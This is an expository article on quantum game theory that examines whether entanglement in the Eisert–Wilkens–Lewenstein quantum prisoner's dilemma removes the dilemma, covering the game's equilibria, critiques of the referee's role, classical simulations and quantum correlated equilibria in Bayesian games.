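The other equilibrium gives each player slightly more. Alice tosses a coin to choose between C and Q, and Bob tosses one to choose between D and X. The four possible outcomes are (0, 5), (5, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5), so each player averages 2.5. If Alice switched to D or X, she would average 2, from payoffs of 1 and 3. Bob would also average 2 if he switched to C or Q. Eisert and Wilkens gave this example in their lecture notes.

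This equilibrium's payoff is closer to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, but the players never both cooperate. The referee never reads CC because one player exploits the other in every round, with chance deciding which.

Landsburg reports that these two are the game's only mixed equilibria, up to a suitable notion of equivalence. The result relies on a general classification in *Nash equilibria in quantum games* (Landsburg, 2011), which proves that an equilibrium strategy never needs more than four rotations and that the four must form one of a few geometric patterns.

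### Other payoffs

If 2R exceeds T + S, both equilibria give each player less than the reward R. The second gives (T + S)/2, which is less than R by assumption. The first gives the average of all four payoffs, which is also the average of (T + S)/2 and (R + P)/2. Both of those are less than R.

A more general argument also rules out every other equilibrium. Under that condition, the players' combined payoff can reach 2R only if the referee reads CC every time. Only one reply to a given rotation guarantees CC, apart from a change of sign that has no effect. Each player would therefore have to use a single definite move, but for any definite move, the other player has a reply that earns 5.

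Benjamin and Hayden chose two other payoff tables to show how much the result depends on the numbers. The next table compares them with the usual one. Its last column covers equilibria in which each player tosses a coin to decide whether to finish with Q. The records are then equally likely to stay as they were or both flip, so matching records give each player (R + P)/2 on average and mismatched ones give (T + S)/2. The players arrange whichever kind has the higher average.

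| R, T, S, P | Mutual defection | Fully random play | Coin toss over Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 0, 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 5, 6, 0, 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| 3, 9, 0, 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 4.5 |

With the second set of payoffs, fully random play gives players less than mutual defection, the ordinary outcome. With the third, it gives them more than mutual cooperation, and Benjamin and Hayden say the dilemma may then be considered removed. But with those payoffs T + S is 9 and 2R is 6, so two classical players could already average 4.5 each by taking turns exploiting each other.

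### What remains of the original claim

Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein published a reply to the comment. There are three points in their favor, and each holds up only in part.

One set of moves that removes the dilemma is enough to show that quantum moves *can* remove it, and (Q, Q) is an equilibrium of the game as defined. But Eisert and colleagues made a stronger claim in their 1999 paper. They wrote that "it proves to be sufficient to restrict the strategic space" to two parameters, which implies that the remaining rotations would change nothing. X is one of those rotations, and it changes the result completely. Another choice of moves can also leave the players worse off. If they may use C, D and X instead of C, D and Q, they have to randomize and get only 2.04 each.

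Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein had considered wider sets of moves before Benjamin and Hayden's comment appeared. A footnote in the 1999 paper covers the case where players may use any operation that quantum mechanics permits on a single qubit. The unique equilibrium is then replaced by a continuous family of equilibria and one isolated equilibrium with a payoff of 2.25. The lecture notes of 2000 cover four nested sets of moves and state that (Q, Q) is no longer an equilibrium once every rotation is allowed. So they knew of the limitation, but the 1999 abstract says without qualification that the game "ceases to pose a dilemma if quantum strategies are allowed for".

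With the usual payoffs, players in both mixed equilibria still do better than the 1 they each get from mutual defection. But with payoffs of 5, 6, 0 and 4, the equilibrium that Eisert and Wilkens recommend gives them less than mutual defection would.

Eisert and Wilkens recommend fully random play because they expect the players to have trouble coordinating on anything better. Rotating the moves turns one equilibrium that gives each player 2.5 into infinitely many others, and Alice and Bob have no way to know which one to use. If both choose the mixture of C and Q, for instance, each gets 2. Fully random play is a *focal point*, an option that people pick because it is conspicuous. Eisert and Wilkens say it is the only equilibrium that stays the same when every move U becomes QUQ†.

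This claim is too strong, because the mixture of C and Q against D and X also stays the same, apart from signs that have no effect. That mixture treats the two players differently, but symmetry between the players is not enough to single out random play either. Both players can toss a coin between W = U(π/2, −π/4) and W followed by Q. W against W gives CD or DC with equal probability, and each added Q only swaps the two, so the players use identical strategies and both average 2.5. Only requiring both symmetries at once singles out fully random play, and it is not obvious that players would give up a quarter of a point each for that.

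### Measuring, discarding and partial entanglement

Besides rotating her qubit, Alice could measure it, let it interact with another particle, or replace it with a fresh one. Eisert and Wilkens found that both kinds of mixed equilibrium remain equilibria when the rules allow all of this. Fully random play then amounts to each player discarding the qubit and returning a random one, which destroys the entanglement that was supposed to help them.

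They also present the 2.5 equilibrium in another form, in which both players measure their qubits and Bob then flips his. The equilibrium is the same because measuring a qubit and ignoring the result has the same effect on it as choosing between C and Q by coin toss.

With less entanglement, some pairs of definite moves are equilibria again. When the opponent plays C or D, X flips the opponent's record with probability sin²γ and the player's own record otherwise. Suppose Alice plays D and Bob plays X. The referee reads CC with probability sin²γ and DD otherwise, so each player earns 1 + 2 sin²γ on average. Alice's best alternative is C and Bob's is Q, and switching would earn either of them 5 sin²γ. Neither gains by switching as long as sin²γ is at most 1/3, which means γ is at most about 0.615.

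Du and colleagues found infinitely many equilibria of definite moves below this boundary and none above it. At any given level of entanglement, these equilibria all have the same payoff, which peaks at 5/3 per player. In the two-parameter game, by contrast, enough entanglement gives each player the full reward of 3.

Beyond the boundary, the players can still randomize. If each plays D or X with equal probability, each has an expected payoff of 1 + sin²γ, and this is an equilibrium until sin²γ reaches 2/3. After that, the mixture must also include C and Q, and the payoff rises smoothly to 2.25 at maximal entanglement.

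Avishai (2013), in *Some Topics in Quantum Games*, used a computer to find a similar boundary in a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs for the two players. The program calculated each player's best replies over a grid of rotations and searched for points where they intersected. Below a critical γ there was an equilibrium of definite moves. Its payoffs began at those of mutual defection and moved toward those of mutual cooperation as γ rose, until the equilibrium disappeared at the critical value.

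### The search for a set that is not arbitrary

If the full set allows too many moves to sustain cooperation and the two-parameter set looks hand-picked, one can ask which other sets can be justified on principle. Frackiewicz and Szopa (2024), in *Permissible extensions of classical to quantum games combining three strategies*, propose testing whether a quantum version of a game depends on the order of the rows and columns in the payoff table. It should not, because that order has no bearing on the original game.

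The extension by Q fails this test. In the quantum recipe, leaving the qubit alone stands for the first row of the table. If Alice's rows change places, leaving the qubit alone means defecting and flipping it means cooperating. Her third move changes its meaning too. Q now acts on top of a defection, and D together with Q is X. Rewriting the table in a different order thus exchanges Q for X without anyone announcing a change of rules:

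| Order of the payoff table | Alice's moves | Bob's moves | Equilibrium payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | C, D, Q | C, D, Q | 3 |
| Alice's rows swapped | C, D, X | C, D, Q | 2.5 |
| Bob's columns swapped | C, D, Q | C, D, X | 2.5 |
| Both swapped | C, D, X | C, D, X | 2.04 |

In the last case, each player defects with probability 14/25, plays X with probability 9/25 and cooperates with probability 2/25. Frackiewicz and Szopa conclude that adding Q creates new games that do not solve the original dilemma.

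A defender of Q could answer that the referee is free to announce that untouched qubits count as cooperation, and that players limited to C, D and Q do cooperate under those rules. But 3 should not be called *the* quantum solution of the prisoner's dilemma, because the same method applied to the same dilemma also yields 2.5 and 2.04.

Frackiewicz and Szopa then worked out which single extra moves pass the test and found three types. One amounts to tossing a coin between C and D, so it adds nothing to the ordinary game. Another makes all four records equally likely whenever either player uses it. The third is an equal superposition of Q and X, which earns on average 4 against D, 0.5 against C and 2.25 against itself. With this third move added, the game has a unique equilibrium in which each player uses it half the time and C and D a quarter of the time each. Each player's average payoff is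 then 2.25, the same as for fully random play.

Frackiewicz, Gorczyca-Goraj and Szopa (2024), in *Permissible four-strategy quantum extensions of classical games*, extended the test to larger sets. The full set of rotations passes, but the two-parameter set common in the literature does not. For games with two extra moves, they found five classes that pass. The set C, D, Q and X belongs to one of them, since relabelling only swaps Q and X.

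A follow-up by Frackiewicz, Gorczyca-Goraj and colleagues (2024), *Nash equilibria in four-strategy quantum game extensions of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, searched all five classes for equilibria in which each player chooses a definite move. Some come closer to Pareto optimality than mutual defection does, but none is fully cooperative. In one class, a player can choose an equal superposition of C and Q. Played against D, it leads to CD or DC with equal probability, and neither player can gain by switching to another move in that set. Each player's average payoff is 2.5, though the referee again never reads CC. *QEGS* (2025) is a software package for analyzing such extensions.

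A different approach is to ask which moves would last in a population. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Iqbal and Abbott (2026), in *Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert–Wilkens–Lewenstein quantum game*, studied this in a coordination game, where both players get a higher payoff if their records match than if they don't. This game is not a prisoner's dilemma, but it is made quantum in the same way.

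Classically, choosing by a fair coin toss is an equilibrium of the coordination game but is not evolutionarily stable. Its quantum counterpart, U(π/2, π/4), is evolutionarily stable at any positive amount of entanglement if players may use only the two-parameter set. If all rotations are allowed, it is still an equilibrium but no longer evolutionarily stable, because infinitely many other rotations earn the same payoffs and selection cannot eliminate them.

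Counting all rotations with identical payoffs as one strategy restores the stability. Iqbal and Abbott regard this as reasonable if the game's payoffs alone determine reproductive success, but not if some rotations are harder to perform or more vulnerable to noise. The result is also fragile. When they changed the payoffs by an arbitrarily small amount that left the classical coin-toss equilibrium in place, the quantum strategy was no longer even an equilibrium at γ = π/4.

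## What the referee contributes, and whether it has to be quantum

The permitted moves determine which equilibria the EWL game has, but no set of moves would help Alice and Bob without a referee. The referee makes the entangled pair, hands out the qubits, accepts only permitted moves, applies J†, measures the qubits and pays the players. Eisert and colleagues described this setup as a source, a set of instruments for the players and a measuring device, and assumed that both players know all of it perfectly.

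Some of these jobs exist in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma too, because somebody has to record what the prisoners say and hand out the sentences. The others are new, and policing the moves is difficult because a player can make X by doing D and then Q. A referee who wants to keep out X has to supply instruments that lock after one use and stop the players from bringing their own.

### How J and J† join the two records

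The referee measures the state J†(A⊗B)J|CC⟩, where A is Alice's move and B is Bob's. The product JJ† equals 1, so inserting it between the two moves changes nothing:

J†(A⊗B)J = [J†(A⊗1)J] [J†(1⊗B)J].

The right-hand side describes a game that starts from two unentangled qubits in the state |CC⟩, with each player's move replaced by a new operation. D commutes with J, so Alice's D still acts on her qubit alone. When J is maximally entangling, her Q flips both records and her X flips only Bob's.

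Phoenix and Khan (2012), in *The Role of Correlation in Quantum and Classical Games*, use this identity to argue that the players' independence is "something of an illusion". A game with an entangled pair is equivalent to one in which each player may operate on both particles.

In the EWL game, Alice's move can change what the referee records as Bob's move. In the original story, her confession can lengthen Bob's sentence, but it cannot change whether he confessed. The entangled pair alone does not let her affect Bob's recorded move, because of no-signalling. She can do so once the referee brings the two qubits together and applies J†.

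### A classical referee with three buttons

In *Classical Rules in Quantum Games*, the physicists van Enk and Pike concluded that the quantum solution to the EWL game doesn't solve the original game and doesn't need quantum mechanics. They contrasted it with Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers. That algorithm solves a problem people already had, and van Enk and Pike knew of no efficient classical method for it.

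Their first argument is that the table for C, D and Q is an ordinary table of numbers. It therefore defines a classical game with three moves, and (Q, Q) is an equilibrium of that game.

A classical referee could run the game with two coins, one for each player, both starting heads up. Each player privately presses one of three buttons: "leave the coins", "turn mine" or "turn both". The referee carries out both instructions, reads heads as C and tails as D, and pays from the usual table. These buttons change the outcome in the same way as C, D and Q respectively, so every payoff matches the quantum table. A fourth button, "turn the other player's", would correspond to X and would remove the cooperative equilibrium here too.

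This game has no entanglement, yet "turn both" gives the players the same reason to cooperate as Q does. That reason depends on a referee who lets one player's choice alter the other's record and who leaves out the fourth button.

Van Enk and Pike's second argument is that "if you change the rules, you change the game". Whether a change is acceptable depends on the problem behind the game. They think an attorney or interrogator who helps the prisoners by giving them an entangled state goes against the spirit of the prisoner's dilemma. The same objection applies to the buttons. An interrogator willing to install "turn both" could just as well stop rewarding lone confessions, which would remove the dilemma.

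*Nonclassical rules in quantum games* (Frackiewicz, 2020) disputes both arguments. Against the first, it shows that a table with three moves leaves out part of the quantum game. Suppose Bob plays an equal superposition of C and X. Alice earns 4 on average whether she plays C, plays D or tosses a coin between them. A quarter turn, the quantum move halfway between C and D, earns her 5, because the amplitudes for the other records cancel. If the game allows only C, D and this superposition, Alice playing D against the superposition is an equilibrium, but it stops being one when partial turns are allowed.

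The three buttons therefore do not reproduce the whole EWL game. But a classical referee can replace them with dials on which each player sets the angles of the chosen rotation, then calculate the probabilities of the four records and draw one at random. Van Enk and Pike mentioned such a model and called it inefficient but valid. The objection limits what the small table can represent but does not refute their main point.

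On the second argument, Frackiewicz compares quantum moves with mixed strategies, which also enlarge the players' choices and need extra equipment, such as a coin, yet nobody says that they change the rules. In both cases, the game always ends in one of the four original outcomes. The comparison fails because Alice can toss a coin in her cell without anyone's help, and it decides only her own statement. Q also affects Bob's statement, but only if the referee applies J and J†.

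### The dispute over a payoff of 2.5

Vyas and Benjamin claimed in 2017 to have found payoffs in a quantum game that no classical version could match. Groisman (2018) sets out their argument and rejects it in *When quantum games can be played classically*.

Vyas and Benjamin gave the players the entangled pair (|CC⟩ + |DD⟩)/√2 and had the referee measure it without applying J†. Alice leaves her qubit alone with probability p and otherwise flips it, and Bob does the same with probability q. Matching records are equally likely to be CC or DD and pay 2 on average. Mismatched records pay 2.5. Each player therefore expects

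(4 + p + q − 2pq)/2,

which reaches 2.5 when one player always flips and the other never does. Vyas and Benjamin called this random strategy R, added it to the C, D and Q table as a fourth move, and entered 2.5 in every cell where either player used it.

Groisman's first objection is that the enlarged table combines two different games. The new cells assume a different entangled pair from the original nine and a referee who does not apply J†. If the referee uses the new procedure throughout, the old moves produce payoffs of 2 and 2.5 as well, so R adds nothing. Groisman's table gives 2.5 for C against Q, but the correct figure is 2, because without J† the referee cannot detect the phase that Q changes. This error does not affect the argument.

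The second objection is that R against R pays 2.5 only if the players have agreed in advance which of them will flip. If they each decide by a fair coin toss, each expects 2.25. The entries for R against the other moves also depend on that agreement. For instance, if Bob's part of R is to leave his qubit alone, Alice gets 2 by playing C against R.

Groisman has the stronger argument here. A classical referee who tosses one fair coin and, on tails, reverses both players' answers would also give each player an average payoff of 2 for matching answers and 2.5 for different ones.

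### Removing the referee's steps

Phoenix and Khan give a worked example of a game without J†. The referee hands out the pair √(3/5)|CC⟩ + √(2/5)|DD⟩, the players may only leave their qubits alone or flip them, and the referee measures the qubits as they come back. If neither player flips, the referee reads CC with probability 3/5 and DD with probability 2/5, so each expects 3·3/5 + 1·2/5 = 11/5. The full table is:

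| | Bob leaves his qubit alone | Bob flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice leaves her qubit alone** | 11/5, 11/5 | 2, 3 |
| **Alice flips** | 3, 2 | 9/5, 9/5 |

The referee still uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but the players are now in a game of Chicken. Each player's best reply is to flip their qubit if the opponent doesn't, and to leave it alone if the opponent does.

A classical referee produces the same table by collecting ordinary answers and reversing both with probability 2/5. If this probability is ε, each player gets 3 − 2ε from mutual cooperation and 1 + 2ε from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 − 5ε and the cooperator gets 5ε. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma while ε is below 1/3 and becomes Chicken when ε is between 1/3 and 3/7.

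Even in the dilemma range the players gain a little, because the referee sometimes turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation. Phoenix and Khan also work out a mixed equilibrium in which each player defects with probability 1 − ε. For neither player to gain by changing strategy, that probability must be 2 − 3ε, for ε between 1/3 and 2/3. The two formulas agree only at ε = 1/2, where each player's expected payoff is 2.25.

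The reversals have to be joint. Phoenix and Khan find that if each answer has its own independent chance of error, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, with the labels exchanged when errors are more likely than not. Independent errors have the same effect as the players using mixed strategies.

Without J†, no rotation can raise both payoffs to 3 at maximal entanglement. Each player's record is C half the time whatever the players do, so CC and DD must be equally likely, and so must CD and DC. Matching records then give each player an average payoff of 2, and mismatched records give 2.5, so neither player can average more than 2.5. Q also becomes useless, because nothing converts its change of phase into a flip.

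Removing only J gives the same payoffs for C, D and Q as removing only J†. Removing both restores the ordinary dilemma.

A faulty source is more dangerous to players who rely on Q. Suppose the referee means to send (|CC⟩ + i|DD⟩)/√2 but the source produces (|CC⟩ − i|DD⟩)/√2. After J†, C and D are swapped in every recorded result. Two players who both choose Q then get 1 each, and a player who defects against Q gets 5. Neither player can detect the fault by measuring their own qubit, since in both states each qubit gives C half the time under any measurement.

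If the source makes this sign error with known probability ε, each player's expected payoff at (Q, Q) is 3 − 2ε, and a defector against Q expects 5ε. In the two-parameter game, (Q, Q) remains an equilibrium until ε reaches 3/7. Noise that completely erases the phase between |CC⟩ and |DD⟩ has the same effect as a wrong sign half of the time, which is above 3/7, so it removes the equilibrium. This noise does not affect the classical referee with buttons, which does not depend on a phase. Phoenix and Khan find that erasing the phase also leaves the payoff table unchanged in their game without J†.

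The referee can also change the game even when it works as intended. In *Quantum Prisoners' Dilemma under Enhanced Interrogation*, Siopsis, Balu and Solmeyer (2018) let the referee entangle a third qubit with the players' two. Mutual cooperation gives Alice 11 and Bob 9, and mutual defection gives each 6. When only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. This is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because if Bob cooperates, Alice gets 11 by cooperating and only 10 by defecting.

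Siopsis and colleagues allow each player four moves, equivalent to C, D, Q and X. With γ at its maximum of π/2, there is no equilibrium in definite moves when the third qubit plays little part. When the interrogator raises the setting that controls the third qubit's part above 0.56, it becomes an equilibrium for both players to leave their qubits alone, with payoffs of 11 and 9. The players' moves and payoff table don't change, so the interrogator alone decides whether they can cooperate.

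### Arguments for a quantum referee

Eisert and colleagues anticipated the objection that a classical judge could do the referee's work. The players could send their angles to the judge, who would calculate the probabilities of the four outcomes and pick one at random accordingly. They replied that this requires the players to send four real numbers, whereas the quantum version uses two qubits, so only quantum mechanics allows the game when resources are limited.

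This saving doesn't help the prisoners because, as van Enk and Pike say, efficiency plays no role in the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison also favors the quantum version because it counts only the qubits' return journey and requires exact angles. To reach the cooperative equilibrium, each player only needs to name one of three moves, which takes two bits. Van Enk and Pike do accept that the amount of communication is an interesting question for other games, in which the players have to work together.

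Eisert and colleagues also argued that the game's probabilities violate Bell-type inequalities. One example is the 44% limit for particles with prepared answers, which entangled qubits exceed. Such limits assume that no information about the measurement on one particle is available to the other.

Van Enk and Pike reply that Bell's limits do not apply, because the players' qubits travel to one place for the final measurement and the classical judge also learns both players' angles before producing any result. Phoenix and Khan generalize the point to any two-player game with a finite list of moves and a single fixed measurement at the end. Such a game amounts to a table of outcome probabilities for each pair of moves, and a classical channel with correlated errors can reproduce that table. Testing Bell's limits requires several different measurements, but the EWL referee always makes the same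 one.

In *Investigations in quantum games using EPR-type set-ups*, Iqbal (2006) argues that a classical imitation cannot be used to deny a game's quantum content. For Iqbal, the interesting question is how the quantum features of the objects used to play a game affect its solutions. That is a reasonable question for physics, but answering it would not show that two prisoners with the original choices could cooperate. Iqbal's own proposals avoid the joint measurement by having each player measure a separate particle.

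Another defence is that every game is played with physical objects, so a referee who handles objects is not foreign to games. Phoenix and Khan correctly list what any playable game needs: objects in some initial state, things the players can do to them, a measurement, and a rule that turns results into outcomes. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has all of these, but its objects keep each player's choice separate. Phoenix and Khan themselves conclude that the fair comparison for an entangled game is a classical game in which players can affect each other's coins.

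Van Enk and Pike also complained that entanglement blurs the line between games in which players can coordinate and games in which they cannot. In a review of quantum games, Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues (2018) answer that game theorists have long studied mediators who communicate with players, and that Nash equilibrium still applies to such games. It does, but a mediator who only gives advice leaves the players' choices as they made them, whereas the EWL referee can alter the record of those choices by applying J†.

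The same review suggests that the entanglement could stand for an economy instead of an official. In a model by the economist Gérard Debreu, what each person can choose depends on what the others choose. A shopper's budget, for example, depends on wages and prices that other people's decisions help set. Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues propose that entanglement similarly restricts the players to the two-parameter set.

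Entanglement does not limit a player's moves, however. An entangled qubit accepts every rotation, and the two-parameter set stays the same whatever the other player does. A market can act as a referee in the looser sense that it turns separate choices into payoffs with nobody in charge, but an ordinary payoff table can already represent that. To do what J† does, a market would have to treat a seller who cooperated as a defector because of something a rival did. Prices don't do this, since they change what a shopper can afford without changing what she has bought.

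### Who enforces the "contract"

Several authors describe entanglement as a contract. The strongest support for this idea comes from *Multi-Player Quantum Games*, in which Benjamin and Hayden study a dilemma with three players. In the ordinary version, each player has a dominant move and gets 2. In the quantum version, one equilibrium gives the players 5, 9 and 5. It holds even if players may do anything to their qubits that quantum mechanics permits, including measuring them or adding extra particles, so it does not depend on a hand-picked list of moves. Benjamin and Hayden conclude that no player can successfully defect and that entanglement "fulfills the role of a contract".

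The game still needs a referee to entangle the qubits and to undo the entanglement before measuring. Benjamin and Hayden also say, when discussing what players could achieve by talking, that a binding contract "amounts to switching to another payoff table entirely". If entanglement acts as a contract, it also changes the payoff table. Entanglement can also leave the players worse off. In another of their three-player games, the ordinary equilibrium is already the best outcome. In the quantum version, any player can gain by abandoning it while the others lose heavily, so every equilibrium of the quantum game is worse.

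Solmeyer, Dixon and Balu (2017) go further in *Characterizing the Nash equilibria of a three-player Bayesian quantum game*, writing that the players are "physically prohibited from breaking the contract". Solmeyer and Balu (2017) likewise contrast entanglement with classical agreements, which people can break, in *Characterizing the Nash equilibria of three-player Bayesian quantum games*.

But Alice can physically break the entanglement by measuring her qubit, or by throwing it away and returning a fresh one. In the two-parameter game she has no reason to, since measuring it when Bob plays Q earns her 2 on average instead of 3. Her incentive to preserve the entanglement comes from what the referee does at the end.

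Solmeyer and colleagues observe that the entanglement in their game at first changes only how the outcomes are correlated, not the players' strategies. They found that the equilibria disappear above a critical amount of entanglement, although one would expect more entanglement, as a stricter contract, to help more. Solmeyer and Balu's computations show the same for several games whose only ordinary equilibrium was already Pareto optimal.

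The referee both writes the terms of any agreement and enforces them. *Quantum Battle of the Sexes Revisited* applies the contract description to a game in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Every equilibrium favors Alice in some versions of that game and Bob in others. These versions differ only in a phase of the starting state, which the referee prepares.

With entanglement, the players no longer need to trust each other, but they do need to trust the referee to keep to those terms. If Alice and Bob both play Q and the referee skips J†, the measurement gives CC or DD with equal probability, and they average 2 instead of 3. They could not tell from the result of a single round whether the referee had cheated.

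### An August 2026 claim that entanglement resolves the dilemma

In *Emergence of Strategic Equilibria from Transverse Field Ising Hamiltonian Dynamics*, Thomas and Balakrishnan (2026) replace the gate J with an operation based on two interacting spins in a magnetic field. The operation's strength s is the interaction strength multiplied by the interaction's duration, and runs from 0 to π/2. The players can only cooperate or defect, and the referee applies the inverse operation before assigning payoffs. Thomas and Balakrishnan conclude that at s = π/2 entanglement "completely resolves the dilemma".

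When both players make the same choice, each gets the usual payoff at every strength s: 3 for cooperating or 1 for defecting. When their choices differ, the cooperator expects 5 sin²s and the defector expects 5 cos²s. Each therefore expects 2.5 at s = π/4, and at s = π/2 the cooperator gets 5 and the defector gets nothing.

A classical referee can do the same by swapping the two answers with probability sin²s whenever they differ. Cooperation becomes the only equilibrium once that probability exceeds 2/5, because a lone defector then expects less than the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation.

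Thomas and Balakrishnan stress that they have changed neither the payoff matrix nor the available strategies. The referee still pays the same amount for each record, but the same choices now have different consequences for the players, and at s = π/2 defection is strictly dominated. For a fair comparison, Eisert and colleagues also require that players who use only classical moves play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. This game meets that condition only at s = 0.

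The version of the operation that gives these payoffs leaves |CC⟩ unchanged, so Alice and Bob start with unentangled qubits. It affects only |CD⟩ and |DC⟩, which appear once the players have made different choices. The paper's measure of entanglement is based on a different starting state, an equal superposition of all four possibilities. In the game, players do better by cooperating because the referee takes the temptation payoff from a lone defector and gives it to the other player.

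## Shared entanglement without a referee

Suppose no referee applies J† or measures the players' qubits. Alice and Bob each receive one particle of an entangled pair, measure it privately, and then choose C or D in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Somebody still has to make the pair, but that person never sees the moves and doesn't set the payoffs. The measurement results can serve only as signals, which each player may follow or ignore.

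### Correlated equilibrium

In 1974 the economist Robert Aumann analyzed how private signals affect play in an ordinary game. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a device picks a pair of moves at random, with probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only their own move. Neither player gains by departing from the recommended move if the other follows theirs.

In the version of Chicken described earlier, each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 2. Suppose the device chooses (C, C), (C, D) or (D, C) with probability 1/3 each. If Alice hears D, she knows that Bob heard C, and she prefers 8 to 6. If she hears C, Bob is equally likely to have heard C or D, so she expects 4 whether she cooperates or defects. She has no reason to disobey either signal. Each player averages 16/3, or about 5.33, compared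 with 4 in the mixed equilibrium without signals.

Entangled particles can sometimes replace the device. In *Quantum Correlated Equilibria in Classical Complete Information Games*, Deckelbaum (2018) lets players process their own particles in any way before choosing a move. If neither player has private information about the game and they move simultaneously, every equilibrium they can reach is also a classical correlated equilibrium.

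The proof uses the fact that players can postpone all measurements to the last step without changing the odds. The results then have a joint probability distribution, so a classical device could draw a pair of moves from it and tell each player their own. If Alice could gain by departing from the device's advice, she could gain just as much by departing from her measurement result, and the quantum plan would not have been an equilibrium.

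The reverse is false. In one of Deckelbaum's games, the players choose 0 or 1 and get 6 each if their choices differ and nothing if they match. A classical device can recommend 01, 10 and 11 with equal probability, which gives each player 4 on average. Measuring the shared state (|01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/√3 directly gives the same probabilities, but the first player can do better by applying the Hadamard operation before measuring. This cancels the amplitude for 11, so the choices differ with probability 5/6 and the player's average rises to 5. Deckelbaum proves that no larger shared state produces the original probabilities in equilibrium either, as long as it is *pure*, meaning that nobody else holds hidden information about it. Players with a quantum signal have more ways to deviate because they also choose how to measure it.

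### Why no signal rescues cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players gain nothing from any kind of signal. A signal can change what Alice expects of Bob, but defecting still earns her 2 more if he cooperates and 1 more if he defects.

Her disobedience can't change Bob's move either. He chooses it from his own measurement, and by no-signalling nothing she does to her particle affects the odds of his results. So take any plan in which Alice sometimes cooperates. She can measure exactly as the plan prescribes, replace every C with D, and gain

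2·P(CC) + 1·P(CD)

on average, where P(CC) and P(CD) are the probabilities of those outcomes under the plan. This is more than zero whenever she would have cooperated at all, so the plan is not an equilibrium. The same argument applies to Bob, and (D, D) is the only equilibrium outcome.

Suppose the entangled pair recommends CC half of the time and DD the other half. Two obedient players average 2. If Alice always defects while Bob obeys, she averages 3, and Bob could gain in the same way. The signals work in Chicken because a player who disobeys a recommendation to cooperate risks meeting a defector and getting 0 instead of 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, that risk doesn't deter disobedience, because defecting gives the higher payoff against a defector as well as against a cooperator.

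The argument uses only the payoffs and no-signalling, so it would also hold for particles with correlations stronger than quantum mechanics allows. It does not apply to the EWL game because the referee applies J†, which lets one player's choice alter the other's recorded move.

### Where entanglement does help

Entanglement becomes useful when each player has *private information*, facts relevant to the payoffs that the other doesn't know. Games with private information are called Bayesian games, and the economist John Harsanyi developed their theory in the 1960s.

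In an example from Landsburg, each player sees a colour, red or green, and all four combinations are equally likely. Neither sees the other's colour. Each then chooses C or D. If both saw red, they get 1 each for making the same choice. If at least one saw green, they get 1 each for making different choices. Otherwise they get nothing.

Without entanglement, Alice and Bob can win with probability at most 0.75. Any definite plan fixes four answers, one for each player and color. To win every time, Alice's red answer must differ from Bob's green answer, Bob's green from Alice's green, and Alice's green from Bob's red. Since there are only two possible answers, these three differences would make Alice's red answer differ from Bob's red answer, but those two must match. Every plan therefore loses on at least one of the four color combinations. A shared random signal only lets them choose among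 such plans at random, so it can't raise the limit.

The players now share the pair (|CC⟩ + |DD⟩)/√2. As before, if they turn their qubits through angles d degrees apart, their results differ with probability sin²(d/2). Alice turns hers through 45° if she sees red and 135° if she sees green. Bob turns his through 0° for red and 270° for green. Each player then measures their qubit and plays the result.

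| Alice sees | Bob sees | Difference between angles | They need | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 45° | Same choice | 0.854 |
| Red | Green | 225° | Different choices | 0.854 |
| Green | Red | 135° | Different choices | 0.854 |
| Green | Green | 135° | Different choices | 0.854 |

The average is cos²(π/8), or about 0.85, the most that quantum mechanics allows in this game. Since both players get the same payoff, neither can gain by deviating, so the plan is an equilibrium. No classical correlated equilibrium reaches this average.

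Deckelbaum's proof doesn't apply here because Alice measures for only one colour. A classical device would need a list of all four answers in advance, and no probability distribution over such lists gives these odds. More generally, Brunner and Linden (2012) show in *Bell nonlocality and Bayesian game theory* that a player's average payoff in a Bayesian game has the same mathematical form as the quantities that Bell's limits constrain. Exceeding those limits takes several different measurements, and private information gives the players a reason to make them. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice has no such reason because she always faces the same decision.

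Karguine (2004), in *Coordination Games With Quantum Information*, adds that when players maximize a joint payoff, entanglement can help only if that payoff depends on the private information of both. If only Alice's information matters, a classical device can draw Bob's answer in advance and tell it to both players. Alice can then choose her answer with the same odds as in the quantum plan, given Bob's answer.

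Deckelbaum did find a game in which shared entanglement beats every classical signal even though no player starts with private information. But its players act in stages, and an extra player has an incentive to pick unpredictable questions for the other three. Those questions serve the same purpose as the colours.

Landsburg's game also shows how shared entanglement differs from a mediator. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2016), in *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information*, compare several kinds of advice in a game of the same form. A trusted mediator who asks both players for their colours can make them win every time, without telling either player anything about the other's colour. The mediator tosses a fair coin for Alice's answer and gives Bob the same answer or the opposite one, as the colours require, so each player sees only a fair coin toss. Auletta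 and colleagues call such advice *belief-invariant*. Quantum advice is always belief-invariant, but players who use it win less often in this game. Its advantage is that they don't have to reveal their information to anybody, which could matter to companies with trade secrets.

### Players who disagree about the best outcome

Like the red and green players, the players in an early example by La Mura (2018) want the same thing. The example is in *Correlated Equilibria of Classical Strategic Games with Quantum Signals*, which first appeared in a journal in 2005. Each player is privately assigned one of three types and says yes or no. If they give the same answer, each loses 900 when their types match and gains 9 when their types differ. Different answers earn nothing. The best classical payoff is 4, and La Mura gets 4.5 from an entangled pair by having each type measure along its own axis.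 La Mura suggests three axes at right angles, but then players of different types would agree only half of the time, and the average payoff would be 3. A payoff of 4.5 requires them to agree three quarters of the time, which means axes 120° apart.

Brunner and Linden's example has two companies bidding for land that they would exploit jointly. One knows whether extraction is cheap, the other whether supply on the market is low. They profit most if exactly one of them bids, and lose money if either bids when costs and supply are both high. With classical advice, each company's average payoff is at most 1.5, and with shared entanglement it can reach about 1.5365.

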